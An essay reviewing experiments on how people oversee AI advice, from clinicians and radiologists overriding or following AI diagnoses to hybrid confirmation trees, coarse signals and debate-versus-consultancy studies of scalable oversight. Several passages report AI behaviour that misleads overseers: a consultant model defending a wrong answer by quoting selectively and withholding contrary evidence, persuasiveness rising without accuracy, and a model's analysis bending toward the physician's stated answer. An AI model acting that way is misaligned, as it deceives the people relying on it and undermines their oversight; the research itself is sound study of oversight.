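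Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues conclude that citations, which are meant to encourage checking, can replace it. That may be right, but the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those already half persuaded by it might have read its sources generously. The number of cases is also small.

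CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, chosen because a clinic could run it on its own computers. On a larger set of questions from the same source, a version of CORA built on GPT-5 answered 93 percent correctly. To improve on its accuracy, physicians working with that version would have needed a catch rate about 13 times their wrongful override rate.

### Errors that doctors and AI share

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial of a more accurate system, in which the same pathologists diagnosed cases with and without the AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of those 120 (22 percent) and agreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis in 93.

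In 12 of the 93, the pathologist went from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's prediction. Only these should be counted as automation bias, because in the other 81 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI.

The pathologists lost far more correct diagnoses by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. With assistance, they were right in 4,804 readings, or 91 percent, up from about 83 percent without it. The AI was right in 5,144, or nearly 98 percent. These totals imply that the pathologists were wrong in 366 readings where the AI was right, a wrongful override rate of 7 percent. An incorrect AI prediction turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one 12 times, so under-reliance led to about 30 times as many errors, though some of the 12 may have been more serious than most of the 366.

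The AI's errors also tended to fall on cases the pathologists found hard. Without the AI, they were right in at most 39 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, or about a third. The pattern was milder in the dermatology study. Before seeing CORA's answer, physicians were right on 73 percent of the questions CORA answered correctly and 52 percent of those it got wrong. An interpreter is therefore likely to be weakest on the cases where the AI most needs correcting. This also limits what experiments with planted errors can show, since a researcher can plant an error in a case that any competent doctor would have diagnosed correctly alone.

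### Doctors who score below the AI they consult

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the pattern of assisted doctors doing worse than the AI alone. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. All the physicians could use conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on the vignettes themselves, without the physicians, its median score was 92 percent.

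The physicians had access to a system that outscored them by a wide margin, yet they gained almost nothing from it. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers ran the comparison. They had refined their prompt in advance, whereas physicians typed whatever occurred to them. The rubric also gave credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, a task that suits language models but that busy doctors find tedious. GPT-4's score of 92 percent therefore doesn't mean that it named the right disease 92 percent of the time.

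A follow-up trial a year later, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), found a clear benefit. It used the same vignettes and scoring scheme with 70 physicians, but with a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its assessment with the physician's, list the disagreements and comment on each. Physicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 percent when it gave a second opinion, and 75 percent with conventional resources alone. In the second-opinion group, the part of the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

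This suggests that the disappointing result of 2023 came partly from giving physicians a chatbot and leaving them to work out how to use it. But physicians had also become more familiar with chatbots by the later trial. Only 16 percent of participants in the earlier trial used them at least weekly, while 33 to 42 percent in the later one described themselves as frequent users.

Even with the better design, the assisted physicians did not score higher than the AI alone, which scored 90 percent according to the paper's abstract and 87 percent according to its text. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. For the second opinions, Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but in the transcripts, the answer appeared to influence the analysis anyway. An official who tells an AI what he thinks before asking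 for its view may get some of his own opinion back, much as Prendergast's employer does from a yes man.

Other trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients, though the physicians using it took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. AI assistance often makes doctors more accurate, but there is little evidence so far that doctors improve a strong AI's accuracy on tasks with an answer key.

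### Why radiologists gain little from good predictions

Economists have made the most careful attempt to explain this. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) describes an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The radiologists estimated the probability of each disease, and the researchers compared these estimates with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

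The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists the clinical history improved their performance on average, but showing them the AI's predictions did not, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI's confidence was high or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI's confidence was low or the radiologist was confident.

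Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors in how radiologists combine evidence. One is "automation neglect", their term for under-reliance on the AI. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist's reading gives odds of 4 to 1 against the disease, and the AI's prediction, based on separate evidence, gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour. Multiplying the odds gives 9 to 4 in favour, a probability of 69 percent. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight takes the square root of its odds, 3 to 1, and ends up at 3 to 4, or 43 percent. The AI has raised her estimate from 20 percent, but she still thinks the disease is more likely absent than present.

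Her other error is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, though both come largely from the same image. If she and the AI see the same shadow and each arrive at odds of 4 to 1 in favour, the right answer may still be close to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If she counts the shadow twice, she gets 16 to 1, or 94 percent. This second error is why AI assistance is harmful in some cases. Radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still benefit from it, though less than they could.

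For an agency, the double counting is probably the more worrying of the two. When an interpreter tells an official that she has looked at the data and agrees with the system, he will take this as two opinions, though he has little more than one if both rest on the same satellite photograph.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds the same underweighting in a new experiment on AI recommendations and in a re-analysis of the radiologists' data. In both, people put too much weight on their own first assessment even though the AI is often more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it is best to assign most cases either to a radiologist working alone or to the AI alone, and hardly any to a radiologist with AI assistance. That would remove the interpreter from many cases. However, they also calculate that assistance would be worthwhile for many more patients if radiologists learned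 to combine the evidence correctly.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Earlier experiments had made over-reliance look like the bigger danger. In the best-known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

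Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the right category for mammograms about 80 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy was 20 percent for the inexperienced radiologists, 25 percent for the moderately experienced and 46 percent for the very experienced.

The table shows these percentages as catch rates and wrongful override rates, alongside the figures for the dermatology and lung studies. The "ratio" is the catch rate divided by the wrongful override rate, and the "ratio needed" is the break-even value at that AI's accuracy.

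| Readers | AI's accuracy | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Ratio | Ratio needed | Accuracy of assisted readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 70% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 62% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 70% | 25% | 19% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 64% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 70% | 46% | 18% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 71% |
| Dermatology questions | 87.5% | 34% | 10% | 3.2 | 7 | 83% |
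| Lung pathology | 97.7% | 22% | 7% | 3.0 | 43 | 91% |

Only the very experienced mammogram readers improved on the suggestions they received, and only by about one percentage point. The ratio needed rises from about 2 to 43 as the AI gets better, while the more skilled readers' ratio stays near 3. Three different tasks can't establish a general rule, and the mammogram scoring is strict, since a rating one category away from the official one counts as an error. But if clinicians' ratios do stay in this range, their corrections lower overall accuracy once an AI is right more than about three quarters of the time.

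AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later eye-tracking study of mammogram readers. The median share of cancers they found fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI had wrongly marked the case as clear. Readers also looked at these cases less closely, which suggests that some of them never formed their own judgement, rather than forming one and overruling it in the AI's favour.

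### A biased model with and without explanations

If an AI system is wrong in a consistent way, an alert clinician might learn to spot the pattern. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. They saw two vignettes without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half of the participants also saw explanations that marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

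Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Unlike the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, this study had a baseline without AI, so it shows that bad advice can make clinicians less accurate than they are with no advice. If the same effects held in a hospital, the AI would lower clinicians' overall accuracy once more than about 20 percent of cases triggered its bias.

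The damage was 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations should have made the bias easy to see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to be able to interpret a system's output correctly, and in this experiment, showing clinicians which features the model had used didn't give them that ability.

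*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate regardless of the label. So some of what researchers call automation bias could be ordinary trust in colleagues, which would remain if a human expert replaced the AI.

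### From vignettes to hospitals and ministries

The researchers made errors much more common than they would be in a good system. The AI was wrong on 30 percent of the later mammograms, and the flawed version of ChatGPT's advice was wrong on half of the vignettes, compared with 2 percent of the lung readings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. It is hard to predict whether the experiments overstate or understate how often doctors would catch errors in practice. Frequent errors might make participants suspicious, so that they catch more than they would in a hospital. But doctors treating real patients have more at stake than volunteers answering questions on a screen, and may check more carefully.

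Most of the participants also worked from written cases and could not find out more about the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that few randomised studies have tested support during a consultation, while the doctor is still gathering information. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. In the dermatology study, the researchers told participants not to consult colleagues or textbooks, so its catch rate measures individual judgement without the help a hospital normally provides.

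Data from real practice are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs as a US health system introduced an AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and nobody can tell which without an independent diagnosis for each scan. Some radiologists still rejected about half of the flags after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them, so an average catch rate may be a poor guide to the particular interpreter an official relies on.

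*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and found no reliable way to tell them apart. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison would probably miss a doctor who occasionally adopted a wrong diagnosis and wrote it up in their own words.

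The AI in several of these studies outperformed the average participant, so the results are more relevant to superhuman output than their age suggests. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-4 Scout are far weaker than the leading models of December 2026, and human specialists supplied or confirmed many of the answers. None of the experiments covers an AI that is right when all the specialists are wrong, because an answer like that would usually be scored as an error.

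The experiments also leave out the official. Suppose an interpreter judges as well as the dermatology physicians did, and the official follows the AI unless she persuades him not to. In 736 cases she would raise 31 good objections and 67 bad ones. If he accepts 64 percent of each kind, he loses a net 23 or so correct answers, compared with 36 if he accepted them all. Rejecting some of her objections limits the harm, but he would still be better off without her. To benefit, he would have to accept her good objections at more than twice the rate of her bad ones, which would be hard because he employs her for the very reason that he can't easily tell the two apart.

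## Experiments on how AI advice is disclosed, explained and checked

Because experts often misjudge AI advice, an institution may gain more from changing the procedure than from looking for better experts. It could make the interpreter commit to an answer before she sees the AI's, give her the AI's reasons, send her only some of the cases, or show her less than the AI's full output. Researchers have studied all of these, mostly using yes-or-no questions with known answers and AI systems much weaker than today's best.

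### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A simple safeguard is to have the interpreter write down her own answer before she sees the AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes this for accountants, who would record an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level before the screen shows a language model's output. An agency could later use such a record to see whether the AI had changed the interpreter's mind. But the proposal leaves open whether this step reduces harmful reliance or just anchors people to their own mistakes.

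The hybrid confirmation tree goes further and never shows the AI's answer to anyone judging the case. A person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They simulated the trees by combining the AI's answers with answers that people had given without AI. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, though in four of them the gap could be due to chance. Over all the data, the advantage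 was about 4.5 points.

A rough example of 1,000 cases, based on the study's averages, shows where the gain comes from. The AI is right in 770 cases and the first person in 690. When the two disagree and the AI is right, people who see its advice switch to its answer 34 percent of the time, while an independent second person sides with it 71 percent of the time. When they disagree and the AI is wrong, people who see its advice keep their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person rejects the AI's answer 47 percent of the time.

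| | Cases | Right with AI as adviser | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| AI right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Both wrong at first | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 735 | 770 |

The tree gets 35 more cases right than the advised person, but no more than the AI would alone. The two people jointly overrule the AI in about 122 cases and are right in only half of them. An official would also want to know how the tree reached each answer, because in this example its answers are right 85 percent of the time when the first person and the AI agreed, but only 62 percent of the time when a tiebreak was needed.

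The tree needs a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most accurate people for tiebreaks. With a strong tiebreaker, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest third of participants and by about 6 for the strongest third.

However, the tree is worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the tree's final answer was right about 12 percentage points less often than an advised person's. People tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, and a shared mistake gets no second look. The tree is more accurate overall because the AI is usually right, so an agency that mainly fears a rare and disastrous AI error might be better off with an adviser.

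### What signal detection theory explains

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here, the two things are correct and incorrect AI advice, and saying yes means accepting advice that contradicts one's own answer. The hit rate is the share of correct advice a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of incorrect advice she accepts. Her discrimination, *d*′, and her response bias, *c*, are

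*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. (This *c* has nothing to do with the catch rate.) A *d*′ of zero means that she can't tell good advice from bad at all, and a positive *c* means that she is reluctant to take advice.

The average hit rate of 34 percent and false alarm rate of 20 percent give a *d*′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6. So people could barely tell good advice from bad, and they were also reluctant to take any. Removing the reluctance alone would help a little. A neutral person with the same discrimination would accept about 58 percent of the correct advice and 42 percent of the incorrect advice, and would get 759 of the 1,000 cases right. At most she could get about 775 right, five more than the AI alone, but she would have to do hardly any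 checking, accepting 91 percent of the correct advice and 82 percent of the incorrect advice.

The tree avoids the problem because people in it need only be good at the task itself and never have to judge advice. A model built on this reasoning correctly predicted which method would win in 37 of Berger and colleagues' 41 comparisons.

### When the AI is far better than both people

The AI's answer falls only if two people separately reject it. If each person is right with probability *p*, and everyone's errors are independent, the tree's catch rate is *p*² and its wrongful override rate is (1 − *p*)². By the break-even rule for interpreters, it then improves on an AI of accuracy *a* only if

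[*p*/(1 − *p*)]² > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Two people who are each right 70 percent of the time can improve on an AI that is up to about 84 percent accurate. If they are each right 90 percent of the time, the limit is nearly 99 percent. When the AI's accuracy is above the limit, the tree adds errors. With a 99 percent accurate AI and two people who are each right 70 percent of the time, errors rise from 10 to 94 per 1,000 cases.

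In practice the limit is lower, because people and AI make some of the same errors. The same group had already tested the tree on six datasets, including two of geopolitical forecasts (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *The hybrid confirmation tree*). The tree beat a majority vote of three people in every dataset, by 2 to 10 points, and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. But the AI alone beat the tree in every dataset, even in predicting rearrests, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than people.

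When the AI's output is superhuman, the tree is therefore a fairly easy way to satisfy a rule that a human must approve each decision, but it will probably reduce accuracy somewhat. An agency can still choose which kind of error to reduce. If missing a threat is much worse than a false alarm, it can set the AI to flag cases even when the probability of a threat is low, and clearing a flagged case then takes two people.

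The tree also assumes that people can answer the question unaided. An analyst can form her own view on whether a video is fake, but she may have none on an AI's plan for rerouting a country's power supply. For output like that, researchers have tried other methods, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge.

### Explanations and forced reflection

Explaining the AI's advice can make it more persuasive whether or not it is right, which would raise the interpreter's hit rate and her false alarm rate together. Many designers hope explanations will instead improve her discrimination, by letting her accept or reject an answer according to whether the reasons make sense. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations did not appear to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Jabbour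 and colleagues likewise found that explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model.

More recently, Berger and colleagues reanalysed about 50,000 decisions from 16 experimental conditions with explanations. They found no clear overall change in either discrimination or willingness to take advice. Dermatologists were no more accurate when they saw the AI's reasons as well as its diagnosis than when they saw the diagnosis alone.

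One task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 51 percent of the time without help, hardly better than guessing, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. Participants who saw explanations, such as highlighted words, without the AI's answer did much worse than the tree. Those who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy beat the tree by 6 points. Those who saw the answer with the influential words highlighted beat it by 4, and those who saw the answer with random highlighting roughly matched it. Some of these differences may be chance, but people seem to have gained more from the answer and the AI's track record than from the reasons. An interpreter who is much weaker than the AI may likewise benefit most from knowing its record on similar cases, if one exists.

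Researchers disappointed with explanations tried "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they can accept advice. For instance, people might have to give their own answer first and then decide whether to revise it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs can reduce over-reliance.

Under-reliance also causes errors. In several of the datasets behind the tree, it was the larger source of error even though people answered before they saw the AI's advice. The dermatology physicians also answered first, and CORA's errors still often changed their minds. Neither result shows that answering first is useless, because neither includes a comparison with people who saw the advice immediately. To find out, an agency would have to assign interpreters to the two procedures at random and measure how often each group catches wrong advice and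 how often it overrides correct advice. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, raising the catch rate by 10 percentage points is worthwhile only if the wrongful override rate rises by less than about half a point.

### Which cases to automate and which to pass on

An institution can decide where it needs people at all, instead of improving how they use advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method for deciding this that requires no theory of why people misuse AI. The method relies on a single curve, called a sufficient statistic because it contains everything the designer needs to know about human behaviour.

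The designer first shows people the AI's probability that a statement is true, for many statements, and records *V*(*x*), how often people are right when that probability is *x*. If the AI is well calibrated, it would be right on its own with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer automates a case if that figure is higher than *V*(*x*), and otherwise passes the case to a person.

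The shape of the curve determines how much to tell people. If it bends upward, like a valley, they should see exact probabilities, because they are right more often when they see two different figures than when they see only the average. If parts of it bend the other way, it can be better to merge some of the figures.

The researchers estimated the curve with 1,501 people recruited online, who each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. They could search the web, but GPT-4o could not. When GPT-4o was completely unsure, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it put the probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to follow it.

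The curve bent upward, so the best policy was to automate those confident cases and show people the exact probability on the rest. The researchers then tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants. The "traffic light" version showed only one of three probabilities, roughly meaning "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true".

| Confident cases | What people see about the cases they judge | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
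|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides | No AI assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Person decides | Exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Person decides | Traffic light | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides | No AI assessment | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides | Exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% | 0 seconds |

Predictions from the first-stage data were within 1.6 points of the actual accuracy of every policy. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than leaving them all to either, and took less than half as much human time as the policies without automation. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others made no measurable difference. An interpreter who handles only the cases the AI is unsure about may therefore not need to see its assessment.

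The participants underused GPT-4o mainly because they were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with the earlier radiology experiment, in which the problem was attributed to doctors giving the AI too little weight. Training that tells interpreters how accurate the AI is won't help much if they are misjudging their own accuracy instead.

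GPT-4o is an old model, and the participants' main advantage over it was a search engine, which current systems also have. As the AI improves, the method automates more cases, and with a superhuman system it might leave people almost none. The method also treats all errors as equally bad. If the AI is 99 percent sure about each of 1,000 cases, about 10 errors will go through unchecked, however serious they are. An agency could send a random sample of the confident cases to its interpreters, who would miss most of those errors but might notice that the AI's calibration had slipped. The method can't be used on questions whose answers nobody can ever check, because nobody could draw the curve.

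It also assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence, as the radiologists and their AI did. Their own model measures how much of the AI's information the person already has, and assumes that people count shared evidence twice.

When the person's information overlaps little with the AI's, AI assistance always helps her. With moderate overlap, assistance helps only if the AI is strong, and a weak AI makes her worse. With high overlap, assistance is never the best option, and the agency should let the person decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. A better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, because it may extract more from the same sources. These results come from theory rather than experiment, but they suggest giving interpreters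 evidence that the AI lacks, such as a conversation with the patient or a call to an embassy.

### Deliberately coarse signals

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a biased adviser speaks in broad categories because nobody would believe an exact figure. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, argue that a designer may want broad categories for a different reason, to compensate for the recipient's errors.

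Suppose an AI estimates a 55 percent chance that a borrower will repay, and the lender should approve any loan above 50 percent. A loan officer who gives this estimate too little weight, and has a slight doubt of her own, may refuse the loan. If she sees only that the estimate is above 50 percent, she can't distinguish this case from one at 90 percent, so she is more likely to approve it. Giving her less information, while still telling her the truth, leads to a better decision in this case.

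Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors, who judged simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI output, some saw the AI's exact score, and others saw only whether it was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 percent. The theory favoured the 50 percent threshold. Participants given that threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7 percent faster than those who saw the exact score.

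Among the fact-checkers, however, the traffic light did no better than exact probabilities. The likely reason is that the loan specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, so anything that pushed them towards its answer made them more accurate, while the fact-checkers could look things up, and an exact figure helped them see when that was worthwhile. Coarse signals therefore seem most useful when the human adds least, but in those cases automation would do even better if the rules allowed it.

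Coarse signals also limit what an interpreter can tell the official. If she sees only "above the threshold", she can't say whether the AI was 51 or 99 percent sure. An agency that uses coarse signals should at least store the exact score, so that someone can look it up if a decision turns out to be important.

### Who the overseer is

The same procedure can suit some overseers better than others. Among the loan specialists, men gained almost four times as much from AI assistance as women, though both did about equally well without it. Less experienced specialists were worse on their own but improved more with AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each person would add another 2.5 points of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues predicted little benefit from tailoring in their fact-checking task, so it may not be worthwhile for every task.

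Overseers also bring their own preferences, which matter most when the AI is unfair rather than inaccurate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

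The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then used the results to train two kinds of AI. A "generic" AI, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" AI left both out, though its other inputs, such as income, could still be correlated with them.

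Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that it would not. Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair AI.

The professionals followed neither the fair AI nor the generic AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But the advice still changed who they chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

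Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Both seem partly right, because people who ignored most of the advice still made decisions that reflected its prejudice. A small bias in the same direction on every decision adds up, so low reliance gives little protection against an AI whose errors all go in that direction.

The experiment also gave participants little reason to resist the AI's advice. Their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Real employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. A more capable AI would not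 change that, so this finding probably applies to superhuman systems better than the measured rates of reliance do.

The Commission's own researchers thus found that human oversight did not prevent the kind of harm that Article 14 relies on it to prevent. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear rules on when to override an AI, continuous monitoring of the resulting decisions, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The interviewees had also wanted more guidance on when to override, and they complained that they seldom learned whether a decision had turned out well, so they could not judge the AI's performance or their own.

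## Experiments in which people judge an AI that knows more than they do

The hybrid confirmation tree doesn't help an interpreter who can't answer the question unaided. Researchers recreate this situation by giving an AI something a person lacks, such as a document or a specialist's skill, and asking the person to judge the AI's answer. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the person reaches it. They call the general problem of supervising a more capable AI "scalable oversight".

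Most of these experiments compare two procedures. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it before deciding. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims, and the judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge could recognise a correct answer they could never have found themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy. Most interpreters today are in that position.

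### Questions about a story the judge can't read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the AIs could read but the judge could not. Each question came with the right answer and a plausible wrong one.

In a debate, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo each received one answer to defend. They wrote their arguments at the same time in each of three rounds and could see only the earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The judge then chose an answer and gave a confidence level. In a consultancy, a single copy, the consultant, defended one answer over three rounds and answered questions from the judge or from another AI in her place. Its arguments could be twice as long, so that judges had about as much to read in both procedures. The consultant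 defended the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50 percent.

Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent after a consultancy, in which one AI argued for an answer, and 88 percent after a debate, in which two AIs argued for opposing answers. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference.

Khan and colleagues examined the mistakes to see why consultancy did worse. In 74 percent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant that was defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that fitted its case and avoided the rest, and the judge could not tell whether contrary evidence didn't exist or was being withheld. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present contrary evidence. When debates failed, it was usually because the debater with the right answer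 had chosen poor quotations, which a more capable AI would probably do less often.

The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive, mainly by generating many versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were. In general, training an AI on human approval can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct. An agency runs a similar risk if it picks a system because its analysts like the explanations.

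The judges in this experiment lacked only knowledge of the story, and could have answered most of the questions by reading it. They were like an analyst whose AI has read ten thousand intercepted messages, who can't read them all herself but can check a quotation. They were much less like an adviser whose AI has reasoned to a result in physics that she can't follow. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that without verified quotations a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right.

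### When the AI has more skill instead of more evidence

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested the same procedures on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The judges were weaker AI models, so the results apply to people only by analogy.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks it helped a little or not at all. Judges who could read the text themselves did better than judges who watched a debate about it. Access to the AI's source material would probably help an interpreter more than any amount of argument about it.

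In a more realistic version, the consultant argued for whichever answer it believed. It was right on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. It convinced the judges about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. When it had an opponent, the judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

Debate therefore raises both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, and this tradeoff gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. The systems in this experiment made many errors, so debate could improve their advice even though it might make a superhuman system's advice worse. Debate may still be worth using for the few decisions where an error would be catastrophic.

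### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people who already held views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, to judge claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued for or against each claim and cited reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, with similar gains in both groups. With consultancy, accuracy stayed at about 60 percent.

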